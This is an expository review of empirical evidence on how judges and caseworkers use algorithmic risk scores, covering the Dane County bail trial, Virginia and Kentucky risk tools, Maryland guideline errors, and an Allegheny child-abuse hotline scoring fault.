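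No experiment has directly tested the most basic prediction from the laboratory work, that judges given a wrong score will make more errors than judges given no score. The main obstacle is probably recruiting judges. Fewer than 6% of the judges Jonnson and Viljoen invited ended up in their experiment, and those who volunteer may be unusually interested in risk tools or unusually sceptical of them. The ethical objection is weaker, provided that the researchers tell the judges about the wrong scores afterwards, because the defendants are fictional and nobody can be jailed because of a wrong score.

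## The randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Harvard's Access to Justice Lab and officials in Dane County, which includes the state capital, Madison, ran a randomized trial in real bail hearings. They gave the court the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a random half of the hearings and withheld it in the rest. The trial could show what a judge does when a real person may go to jail, which experiments with invented defendants cannot. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, believe it was the first randomized trial of algorithmic risk scores in real criminal cases.

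### Who took part and what the court saw

The trial covered people who were still in custody at their first court hearing after arrest. It left out people who received a citation instead and those accused of misdemeanors who had already paid a standard bail amount. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and the court received a printout from the tool only if the number was even.

In every case, the court had the charges and a sworn police statement and heard from a prosecutor and a public defender. The printout added the PSA's scores for the risk of missing court and of a new arrest, its violence flag, the record they were based on, and a recommendation. The recommendation came from a county policy that combined the scores with local priorities.

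The court's two main options were a signature bond and cash bail. A signature bond lets the defendant leave on a promise to return, without paying anything in advance. Cash bail requires a deposit before release, and Wisconsin has no bail bond companies to put up the money. Some defendants do pay, so cash bail does not always mean detention.

The main analyses use cases from the first year, with a year of follow-up. They include only each person's first hearing in the study, which leaves 1,891 cases, 948 with the printout and 943 without. Nearly four-fifths of the defendants were men.

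*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the staff who prepared the printout sometimes searched criminal records more thoroughly than the prosecutors did. Both lawyers received copies, usually minutes before the hearings began, and the court often asked them to explain why they disagreed with the printout. Any change in decisions could therefore have come from the score on the printout, better facts about the defendant's record or the lawyers' arguments.

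### The number of judges

Greiner and colleagues report that one court commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted "the overwhelming majority" of the hearings, so the trial is close to a study of one person. Accounts of the trial refer sometimes to "the judge" and sometimes to "judges", but in Dane County commissioners handle first appearances and judges take over afterwards.

Hanson told the researchers that he looked first at the score for missing court and the record behind it, especially any dates missed in the past two years. He then checked for a pending case and looked at the score for a new arrest. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which he thought too coarse. He was also sceptical of the recommendation, which he suspected was based more on a debate about community standards than on evidence. He called the PSA the best tool he had and believed it improved his decisions. When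 a researcher asked, he said he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new crime or time in jail.

### Agreement with and without the printout

The staff's software calculated a recommendation for every case, including those where the court never saw it. This let Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues count how often decisions matched the recommendation in both groups (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024).

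| | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Signature bond where the tool recommended it | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The commissioner made the same choice as the tool in 75.5% of cases when he saw its recommendation and in 69.9% when he did not. Seeing the printout therefore increased agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10. He departed from about a quarter of the recommendations he saw, usually to be more lenient.

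The printout made cash bail more common when the tool recommended it and less common when it did not. These effects cancelled out, as in the experiment by Skeem and colleagues, so the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed.

### Sorting defendants by what they would do

More agreement is an improvement only if the recommendations are right. Imai and colleagues tried to find out whether the printout led to harsher decisions for the defendants who needed them and more lenient ones for those who did not. Their method has four steps:

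1. Imagine each defendant under a signature bond, under bail of up to $1,000 and under higher bail, and ask whether he would miss court each time. Assume that harsher bail never makes this more likely.
2. Sort defendants by the answers. "Safe" defendants would come to court on a signature bond, "preventable" ones would come only if bail were high enough, and "risky" ones would miss court whatever the decision.
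3. Nobody can observe how one person would behave under three decisions, so estimate each defendant's chance of belonging to each group. Do this by comparing people with similar ages, charges and records who received different bail.
4. Within each group, compare the decisions made with and without the printout. If the printout helps, safe defendants should get fewer cash bail orders and preventable ones should get more.

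For missed court dates, Imai and colleagues estimated that 67% of defendants were safe, 13% preventable and 20% risky. The printout had little overall effect on decisions in any of these groups. They repeated the analysis for new crime and new violent crime. They found some signs that the printout made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk, and harsher for men at risk of committing violent crime. They treat these patterns as suggestive because the sample had only 400 women and 109 defendants with a new violent offence.

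The third step is the weakest because its estimates are reliable only if the data include everything that affected both the bail decision and the defendant's behaviour. The commissioner sometimes also heard about a defendant's job, family and time in the county, but the data didn't include these details. Imai and colleagues checked how much such gaps might matter and found that their results were largely stable, although the estimates for women became very uncertain.

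### Comparing errors without seeing all of them

Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid that assumption by asking only what each defendant would have done on a signature bond. They count two kinds of error. The first is giving a signature bond to somebody who then misses court or commits a crime. The second is requiring cash bail from somebody who would have done neither on a signature bond. Because of the selective labels problem, the second kind can't be observed in any single case.

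Randomization still makes it possible to compare the two groups, because the share of defendants who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond should be about the same in both. Each of these people got either a signature bond, in which case their good behaviour is on record, or unnecessary cash bail. If fewer of them got signature bonds in one group, more of them must have got unnecessary cash bail in that group.

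Among defendants without the printout, 52.4% received a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 53.1% of those with it. Unnecessary cash bail was therefore about 0.7 percentage points less common with the printout, though its rate in each group is unknown.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error. The table shows a simple version of the calculation, without statistical adjustment, based on the counts published by Imai and colleagues. Each figure is the error rate with the printout minus the rate without it, in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval.

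| Outcome | Signature bond, then misconduct | Unnecessary cash bail | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court | +0.2 (−3.6 to +4.0) | +0.6 (−3.9 to +5.1) | +0.8 (−6.6 to +8.1) |
| New crime | −1.1 (−4.8 to +2.7) | −0.7 (−5.2 to +3.8) | −1.7 (−9.0 to +5.5) |
| New violent crime | +0.8 (−1.0 to +2.6) | +1.2 (−2.9 to +5.3) | +2.0 (−3.0 to +7.0) |

Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, in which 18% of defendants missed court, rather than 29% as in the earlier version. Their estimates will therefore differ somewhat, especially for missed court.

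### The recommendation on its own

No court released or detained anybody on the recommendation alone, but the trial data show a limit on how well doing so could have worked. Among defendants without the printout, the commissioner gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail. Of all the defendants without the printout who received signature bonds, only 36 committed a new violent offence. By that measure, cash bail would have been unnecessary for at least 159 of the 195.

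The commissioner also imposed cash bail on 89 people for whom the tool recommended a signature bond. Even if none of the 89 would have committed a violent crime, following the tool would have produced at least 70 more unnecessary cash bail orders among the 943 defendants, or about 7 in every 100 cases.

Ben-Michael and colleagues use a more refined version of this reasoning that allows for sampling error. They conclude that the recommendation alone would have produced substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner did, whichever outcome they used. The recommendation was also less accurate overall at predicting new violent crime. For missed court dates, the commissioner was clearly better only if one unnecessary cash bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed court date. When the researchers gave the same information to Llama 3, an open language model, its decisions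 were also harsher than the commissioner's.

Angelova and colleagues, by contrast, found that most bail judges did worse than the tool, but they compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Dane County's recommendations as they stood, which called for cash bail in 36% of cases, while the commissioner working alone imposed it in 25%. Part of the tool's poor performance may therefore come from the county's threshold, which a court could correct without changing the scores.

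### Results from the full trial

The 1,891 cases are only about 40% of those in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, January 2024) summarised the complete results. The printout moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond with the printout and 58% without it. Most of the difference was in the share given bail of $500 or less, which was 30% with the printout and 19% without it.

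The share of defendants with a new offence was 28% with the printout and 27% without it, a difference well within what chance could produce. Danser and colleagues also found that the printout had no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or racial fairness.

They offer two possible explanations. The PSA may have ranked defendants poorly in Dane County, since people with high and low scores for missing court missed it at surprisingly similar rates. Or the bail decision may have made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that it would have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants.

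If the second explanation is right, unchanged crime rates are weak evidence about automation bias. The commissioner could have followed many wrong recommendations, or corrected many of his own mistakes, without much effect on crime. The result for days in jail is more reassuring, because a large increase in unnecessary detention should have shown up there.

### What the null result can rule out

The trial is good evidence that this commissioner did not defer to the tool in every case. If he had, cash bail would have risen by about ten percentage points.

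The trial provides much less evidence about whether the influence the judge did accept was harmful. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise, but the trial was small for this purpose. By the simple calculation above, it had an 80% chance of detecting a change in total errors only if that change was at least about ten percentage points for missed court or new crime, or seven for violent crime. The printout raised agreement with the recommendation by only 5.6 points. If it moved decisions only towards the recommendation, it changed about 56 in every 1,000, and the trial could not reliably have shown whether those changes were all mistakes or all improvements.

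The confidence intervals also account only for the limited number of cases, not for differences between judges. Another commissioner might have followed every recommendation or ignored the printouts, and more hearings before Hanson would not reveal that. Hanson was also an unusually well-informed user, who had met the researchers before the trial and could explain which parts of the printout he distrusted.

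Learning may have made the two groups of cases more alike. Hanson said that as he got to know the PSA, he became better at guessing what it would have shown in cases without a printout, although he could not be sure of his guesses. If he used those guesses, the comparison understates the tool's influence. Imai and colleagues included only first arrests during the study, partly for this reason, and report evidence that the printout in one case did not affect decisions in others. Excluding repeat arrests removes cases in which Hanson might have remembered a person's score, but he could still have learned how the scoring works. Half of his cases had no printout, so he kept practising without one, which may have limited any complacency.

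The error comparison also assumes that the printout affected defendants' behaviour only through the bail decision, which is questionable for two reasons. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), a county official, wrote in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that defendants were told they were in the study and that the commissioner usually mentioned the printout in open court. More importantly, Greiner and colleagues report that when the commissioner referred a defendant for supervision without setting the level, the pretrial office used the tool's level in cases with a printout and its own judgement in the others. If the tool's levels prevented more misconduct than the office's own choices, the commissioner's decisions with the printout would look better than they were.

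### Estimating commission errors

The trial can provide a partial estimate of commission errors. Suppose the tool recommends cash bail for somebody who would have behaved well without it. If the commissioner overrides the tool and grants a signature bond, the good behaviour appears in the records. If the commissioner made fewer of these correct overrides with the printout than without it, that would mean wrong recommendations were causing extra cash bail.

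Ben-Michael and colleagues made this comparison separately for the two kinds of recommendation and found no significant change. They conclude that the commissioner did not necessarily override the tool correctly. The results give no sign of extra commission errors, but each comparison used only part of an already small sample.

The agreement figures give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. When the tool recommended cash bail, the printout raised the commissioner's use of it by 8.3 points, with an interval of 0.8 to 15.8. If the printout swayed him equally whether its recommendation was right or wrong, his excess commission error rate for these recommendations was also about 8 points. If he was better at resisting wrong recommendations, the rate was lower. For signature bond recommendations, the same reasoning gives about 3 points, and that figure could easily be zero.

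Both figures are far below the 29 points that a wrong AI rating added in the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, or the 57 points that false alerts added among medical students. The comparison is loose because participants in those studies had evidence in front of them that contradicted the machine, while many of the PSA's "wrong" recommendations were forecasts that nobody could have recognised as wrong at the time. Since we don't know which ones the commissioner could have caught, we cannot use the trial to separate automation bias from reasonable use of an imperfect tool.

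A similar trial at sentencing could measure agreement in both groups, but errors would be harder to count because sentencing has no single standard like the one for cash bail. At the time of the Dane County trial, Wisconsin law allowed cash bail only in the amount needed to ensure that the defendant returned to court, so ordering it for someone who would have returned anyway was an error under the law.

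## Court records before and after risk tools arrived

Without a randomized trial at sentencing, researchers have looked for the effects of risk tools in ordinary court records. These records cover many judges over many years, whereas the Dane County trial mostly tested one commissioner over two and a half years. But these courts did not withhold scores at random, so researchers have had to use the tool's own rules or the date it was introduced to find a fair comparison.

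### Virginia's sentencing cutoff

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia's nonviolent risk assessment, which went statewide on 1 July 2002. It applies to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who have no violent record and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. A prosecutor or probation officer fills in the worksheets. The judge receives a cover sheet with the guideline range and, just below it, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". A tick means the defendant scored below the cutoff. The exact score is on a later page, and the sheets don't give a percentage chance of reoffending.

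Two defendants who score one point apart have nearly the same estimated risk, but if the cutoff falls between them, only one gets the recommendation. If judges ignored the tool, sentences should change smoothly as scores rise. A sudden jump at the cutoff would show that the recommendation had an effect. This test would not work if officials adjusted scores to get the recommendation for people they favoured, so Stevenson and Doleac checked whether age, race, sex, criminal record or offence also jumped at the cutoff, and found no sign that they did.

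Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found in a working paper that defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and received sentences about 23% longer. In their *Online Appendix* (2023), the estimated difference in sentence length is 1.75 months, against an average sentence of 10.7 months. The margin of error is about 1.6 months, so the true difference could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

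The tick therefore changed sentences for people who were almost equally risky. Automation bias could explain this, since a judge who looked at the exact scores would have seen how little separated defendants on either side of the cutoff. Another possible explanation is that Virginia judges must give written reasons for any sentence outside the guidelines, and a tick brings diversion within them. A judge would have to justify diverting someone just above the cutoff, but not someone just below it.

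Some of the jump may reflect plea deals that prosecutors offered and judges then approved, rather than judges' own responses to the risk assessment. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the lawyers can see the assessment while they negotiate.

### Why incarceration did not fall

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the tool had reduced incarceration, as the legislature intended. They compared eligible defendants with people convicted of other felonies, before and after the tool arrived. If sentencing changed only for eligible defendants, the tool was probably the cause.

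The 64,675 felony cases showed no clear change. According to estimates in the appendix, the share of eligible defendants sent to jail or prison rose by 1.0 percentage point (95% confidence interval −0.7 to +2.7). Sentences lengthened by about 4%, with an interval that just includes zero. New felony convictions within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points (−0.3 to +1.9).

These figures rule out automatic deference. If judges had followed every recommendation to divert and imposed no custody, incarceration would have fallen by about 19 points. If they had instead given a year in jail to the low-risk defendants who were facing prison, it would have fallen by about 7 points. In the working paper, judges followed only 44% of recommendations to divert.

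The tool still influenced judges. The working paper estimates that sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of eligible defendants with the lowest predicted scores, and about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest. Judges appear to have treated a blank box as advice against diversion, although the state had recommended no extra punishment for these defendants. The harsher sentences cancelled out the more lenient ones.

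A blank box deserves only a little weight. People above the cutoff do reoffend more often on average, but the tool's AUC among these defendants was only 0.579, not far above chance. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine learning model with many more inputs and reached only 0.591. They suspect both figures are low partly because the defendants were so similar that they were hard to rank. The records do not show how accurately judges ranked the same people without the tool, so they cannot show whether judges gave it too much weight.

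### Who received leniency

Virginia's tool adds 13 points for being under 30, but only nine for having served five or more adult terms in custody. Judges, however, were more lenient with younger defendants. Among defendants with the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge, those under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants did, according to the appendix. In the working paper, judges were also 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert them, whether or not the box was ticked.

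After the tool arrived, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. It would have risen by about 15 points if judges had followed the tool completely. Stevenson and Doleac attribute the judges' leniency toward young defendants to a long-standing belief that young people are less to blame for their crimes.

Judges who reduce a sentence because the defendant is nineteen have not let the score replace their own judgment. This is evidence against the strongest version of the automation bias worry, but it does not show that they checked the score, because they can tell that a defendant is young without reading the worksheet.

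The departures were less favourable to black defendants, who received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. Adjusting for the richer machine learning score made almost no difference. Statewide, the working paper found no clear change in the racial gap after the tool arrived. But among the half of judges who responded most strongly to the cutoff, sentences for black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. Stevenson and Doleac call this a red flag but hesitate to generalise from it, since these judges may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

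### Judges used the tool less over time

The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the tool's first two years. It had shrunk by fiscal years 2004 and 2005, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who received diversion also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017.

In Virginia, judges agreed with the tool less often as they gained experience with it, whereas laboratory research on complacency would suggest a rise. This is good evidence that judges do not inevitably become more deferential as a tool becomes familiar.

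This evidence is a weaker test of complacency itself. Court records show whether judges agreed with the tool, but not whether they checked it, so a judge who throws the sheet away unread looks the same in the data as one who studies every item and disagrees. The tool was also much less accurate than most laboratory aids, so judges had less reason to trust it. A more accurate tool might have produced complacency in the same courts.

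Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the tool attracted attention while it was new and training sessions reminded people to use it, or that judges tried it and found it unhelpful. In one survey, only half of Virginia judges said they always or almost always considered its results. Uneven feedback may also have contributed, since judges hear mostly about the diverted offenders who are arrested again. Over several years, judges could learn to distrust recommendations for leniency even if most were sound.

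### A more favourable account of Virginia

Tulane University's press release *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* seems to contradict these results. It describes research led by Yi-Jen Ho on more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. Ho and colleagues report that the tool's recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Jail terms were nearly a month shorter for people with a recommendation. The release calls the tool "AI", but the offences and the recommendations match Virginia's points checklist.

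Most of the conflict comes from the studies making different comparisons. Ho's figures are for people who received a recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac also found more lenient sentences just below the cutoff, and "nearly a month" falls within their margin of error. They found no overall fall in incarceration because they also counted people above the cutoff, who received harsher sentences than before. That comparison required cases from before the tool arrived. According to the university's description, judges already had scores in the convictions Ho examined, so those cases alone could not show how the tool had changed total incarceration.

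The two teams disagree more seriously about reoffending. Ho reports that about 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge followed the tool's recommendation of an alternative punishment, compared with 25.7% when the judge incarcerated them instead. He concludes that following the tool reduces both incarceration and crime. But judges chose which low-risk people to lock up, and may have chosen those with worse records or other warning signs. If so, the incarcerated group reoffended more partly because its members were already riskier.

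Comparing defendants just above and just below the cutoff is fairer because the two groups were so similar. In the working paper, those just above it were more likely to be incarcerated but 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. The result is not conclusive, since Stevenson and Doleac found no significant difference in new convictions, but it does not support the claim that the extra incarceration caused more crime.

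Both teams found that black defendants fared worse than white defendants with similar scores. Ho's team traces this to low-risk cases, in which judges more often refused black offenders the alternative punishment that the tool recommended. In the working paper, the racial difference in diversion was clear only among people without a recommendation. A judge who trusts a low score less when the defendant is black is using the tool selectively, as some lay participants did in the experiments.

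### Kentucky added recommendations to its bail scores

Kentucky has used a formula to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). The version that took effect in March 2011 had twelve questions. For example, a pending case added seven points and a past felony conviction added one. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A court officer phoned a judge with details of the case and could mention the risk level but not the number of points. The judge then set bail within a few minutes.

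In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. They could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) evaluated the law as a whole. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. The same pattern appeared in two states, at bail in one and at sentencing in the other.

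Albright asked the narrower question of whether the recommendation affected judges who already knew the risk level. Her data cover about 131,000 cases up to June 2013. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31% among low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. Judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

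Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk to isolate the effect of the recommendation. After the law, only those on the moderate side had a recommendation for lenient bail. They also had a lower risk label and somewhat lighter records, but both differences existed before the law, so she subtracted the earlier gap in lenient bail from the later one. The table gives this gap between neighbouring groups, in percentage points.

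| Dividing line | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or high risk (recommendation on one side only) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low or moderate risk (same recommendation on both sides) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The second row allows for the possibility that some judges started to hear risk levels only when the law required it, which could account for part of the 6.2 points. At the line between low and moderate risk, the label changed but the recommendation did not. The gap there before the law was 80% of the gap afterwards, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation had an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

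Only 16% of defendants just above the line received lenient bail, so the increase of 30–40% amounts to about five or six more people in every hundred. The estimate is less certain than its narrow range suggests, because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law.

Her simplest evidence concerns people accused of misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges could see without a formula that these people were low risk, yet the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for this group too, from 66%. The recommendation must have influenced judges in some way other than by informing them about risk.

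### Following the recommendation to avoid blame

Albright uses a simple model to show how a recommendation that reduces blame could change decisions. In slightly simplified form, a judge demands money bail when:

chance of misconduct if released × blame for it > chance that money bail leads to detention × cost of detaining the defendant

Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released, and counts the harm to the judge's own reputation from misconduct as 10 units. Money bail would lead to detention half the time, which the judge counts as a harm of 3 units. The expected harm is 2 units for release and 1.5 for money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If the legislature then recommends release, the judge can point to that recommendation if something goes wrong. The harm to the judge's reputation from misconduct falls to 7 units, and the expected harm of release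 falls to 1.4. The judge now releases the defendant, even though the judge still believes the risk is 20%.

Unlike Skitka's students, most of whom had not checked the gauges, this judge may have read the whole file. If so, a lighter docket would change little, but changing who takes responsibility for the outcome might help.

Fear of blame can also push judges towards detention. Albright describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a deadly crime. Critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. A recommendation can therefore protect lenient officials from blame when they follow it, but expose them to blame when they are more lenient than it advised.

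Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders gives the idea some support. The tool could only recommend longer sentences, which it did by raising the top of the guideline range for people with high scores. But in the working paper, sentences for rape fell by about 24% after Virginia introduced the tool. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges a second opinion to cite if someone they had sentenced leniently reoffended. Several judges had told them this in interviews. They call it the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender who featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s.

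The rest of the sex offender evidence does not fit a simple explanation based on political cover. Stevenson and Doleac report in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* that sentences for sexual assault rose sharply, although the state had also changed how it calculated the guideline sentence for that offense. Even with cover, judges did not follow most diversion recommendations for nonviolent offenders, perhaps because cover matters less in a theft case that no newspaper will report.

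Kentucky's results also have other possible explanations. Albright found strong evidence that recommendations do more than inform judges about risk, but she did not measure judges' concern about blame. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, or because agreeing was easier than giving a reason. Some may have accepted it without much thought, which would be close to automation bias. Any of these would make lenient bail more common for the same defendants.

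A study of miscalculated sentencing guidelines comes closer to the laboratory design. Albright reports that Bushway and colleagues used the calculation mistakes to test whether recommendations affect sentences, and that recommendations mistakenly set too high or too low changed the sentences judges imposed. A judge who knew of a mistake would have had little reason to follow it, so failing to check the calculation is a more natural explanation here than blame avoidance. The guidelines were not risk instruments, but the finding suggests that judges can pass on a clerical error in an official recommendation.

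### What happens when researchers pool the studies

Virginia and Kentucky are only two states, and both introduced their tools in unusual ways. In 2019 Jodi Viljoen, who also worked on the experiment with judges and a teenage defendant, and several colleagues published a meta-analysis of 22 studies on what happened when courts and other agencies adopted risk tools. The studies covered more than 1.4 million adults and adolescents.

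On average, risk tools were associated with fewer restrictive placements, such as detention or prison (odds ratio 0.63). If half of defendants would have gone to a restrictive placement without a tool, about 39% would have with one. Reoffending also fell slightly (odds ratio 0.85).

Viljoen and colleagues also had two people rate each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design had distorted the result. When they removed the studies with a high risk of bias, neither reduction remained statistically significant. They rated the overall evidence that tools reduce restrictive placements as weak. A court that adopts a tool often changes other policies at the same time, and a simple comparison of the years before and after counts the effects of those changes as effects of the tool.

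Even a precise average would say little about automation bias, because opposite changes like those in Virginia would cancel out.

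## Whether judges catch the wrong recommendations

In a few places, researchers have been able to tell good advice from bad in real decisions. In Maryland, court staff miscalculated some recommended sentences. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault caused child-abuse hotline workers to see some wrong risk scores. In a mid-Atlantic city, economists worked out whether bail judges who overrode a risk tool did better than the tool would have.

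### Miscalculated sentences in Maryland

Judges in Maryland's circuit courts receive an advisory sentence recommendation, which court professionals calculate on a worksheet from the facts of the case. In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) looked for cases in which the recommendation did not fit the facts, apparently because somebody had made a mistake.

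Worksheet errors are unrelated to the judge's views, so Bushway and colleagues could use them to distinguish judges being influenced by a recommendation from judges already agreeing with it. If two similar robbers get different recommendations because someone miscalculated one recommendation, and their sentences differ in the same direction, the error probably caused the difference in sentences.

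The guidelines affected sentences for drug and violent crimes. For violent crimes, judges readily followed recommendations that were mistakenly too low but discounted those that were mistakenly too high. Bushway and colleagues found no such difference for property and drug offences, which are simpler and more common.

Judges who never questioned the worksheet would have followed recommendations that were mistakenly high as often as those that were mistakenly low, so judges in violent cases were clearly using some judgement. They may not have found the error itself, because an experienced judge who knows that a crime usually gets eight years can think twelve is too long without redoing the calculation. It is less clear why the same judge would accept a recommendation of four. One possible reason is that a low recommendation protects a lenient judge from criticism, as Albright (2025) suggests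 for bail, and accepting it for that reason would not be automation bias.

Plea bargaining is another possible explanation. If lawyers sometimes agreed to a worksheet that understated the crime, a judge who followed it was approving a deal. Bushway and colleagues think the discrepancies were real mistakes, unrelated to the preferences of anyone who handled the case later. That seems reasonable for the property and drug cases, where mistakes in both directions had similar effects, but less certain for violent crimes.

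Experience reduced mistakes. Staff made fewer on common offences, and people who completed more worksheets had lower error rates. Judges may therefore see the most mistakes in unusual cases, where they are least sure what the recommendation should be. Parole boards then undid much of the effect of the remaining mistakes, so the guidelines had little net effect on the time people served.

The advice in Maryland came from people filling in a form. Judges might treat a computer's output differently, but officials also fill in Virginia's risk assessment by hand, so a mistake there would reach the judge in much the same way. A more important difference is that a guideline gives the judge a sentence length, which could act as an anchor, while a risk score does not. A wrong risk score would therefore probably change sentences less than a wrong guideline recommendation would.

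### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied workers who decide whether reports of child abuse or neglect need an investigation. From August 2016 the county gave these workers a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the score for removal was 18 or higher, the screen also showed a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to turn the case down.

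The fault made the database return zeros for some facts that the county's records contained. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some families wrongly got the flag and others wrongly did not.

| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Should have had the flag, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Should have had the flag, after the tool arrived | 71% |
| Displayed the flag, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
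| Displayed the flag by mistake | 57% |

Workers rejected the flag more often when it was wrong, but they still investigated more than half of the families flagged by mistake. They would have investigated some of those families anyway because of what the caller said.

The table allows a rough guess at the excess commission errors. Before the tool existed, workers investigated about 45% of all cases and 58% of those that would have deserved the flag. Without the flag, they would probably have investigated the wrongly flagged families at a rate somewhere in between, so the mistaken flag may have raised those families' chance of an investigation by between 0 and about 12 percentage points. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not measure this directly because they could not reproduce the fault for earlier cases.

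Workers did much better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Families who should have had the flag were about equally likely to be investigated whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

These corrections seem to have been sound. When social workers visited the families with underestimated scores of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

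By contrast, workers investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families whose displayed scores were correct, except at the top of the scale. This may be because workers can easily see in the file a history that the computer missed, but would find nothing there to reveal an inflated score. The inflated scores may also have been only slightly wrong.

None of this proves that workers noticed the mistakes. A worker who considers the call and the records separately from the score will often act on the family's real risk, and will seem to catch errors without knowing the score is wrong. That is still encouraging, because these workers had clearly kept looking for information themselves.

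The workers also had favourable conditions for catching wrong scores. They could hear the caller's account and look up hundreds of details about the family, and they had learned to do the job without a score. The tool showed them only the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of the facts behind it might have exposed the fault, or might have led workers to trust the list and stop opening the records. They also ask whether people who started the job after the tool arrived would do as well. The same question applies to judges who have never worked without a risk assessment tool.

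Hotline workers are an imperfect stand-in for judges. Their decisions are provisional, since a social worker visits the family before the county does anything more, whereas a bail judge can jail someone immediately. The visit also shows whether an investigation was worthwhile, but a judge who detains a harmless man never finds out that he was harmless. Most importantly, a judge with a few minutes and a short report may have no separate records to consult.

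The study also doesn't show whether the workers' discretion improved decisions overall. In a 2022 draft of their own study, Angelova and colleagues point out that research of this kind can't measure the effect of discretion on accuracy. A worker might correct most of the miscalculated scores and still make many bad decisions when the score was right.

### Scoring the overrides of bail judges

Angelova and colleagues measured that effect for the 62 bail judges described earlier. They used 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. For each judge, Angelova and colleagues did the following:

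1. They found the risk score at which the tool, deciding alone, would have released the same share of defendants as the judge did.
2. They estimated how many people at or below that score would have missed court or been arrested if all of them had gone free. Because cases reached judges more or less at random, the researchers could plot misconduct against release rates for all the judges and extend the line to a release rate of 100%.
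3. They subtracted this estimate from the misconduct rate among the people the judge had actually released.

For example, the tool recommended release for just over 80% of defendants, and the misconduct rate for that group was 13.8%. If a judge also released about 80% of defendants, and 17% of them missed court or were arrested, the judge did about three percentage points worse than the tool.

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the tool had chosen whom to release, with a margin of error of about one point. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the tool, both in their 2022 draft and in the article that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025. The margin of error for that share is about 12 points, so the true share could be below 80% or close to 100%.

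The result holds up under other assumptions. When the researchers relied less on extrapolation and assumed the best case for judges about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, the share was 91%, so the judges' worse results can't be explained by a focus on serious crimes over missed court dates.

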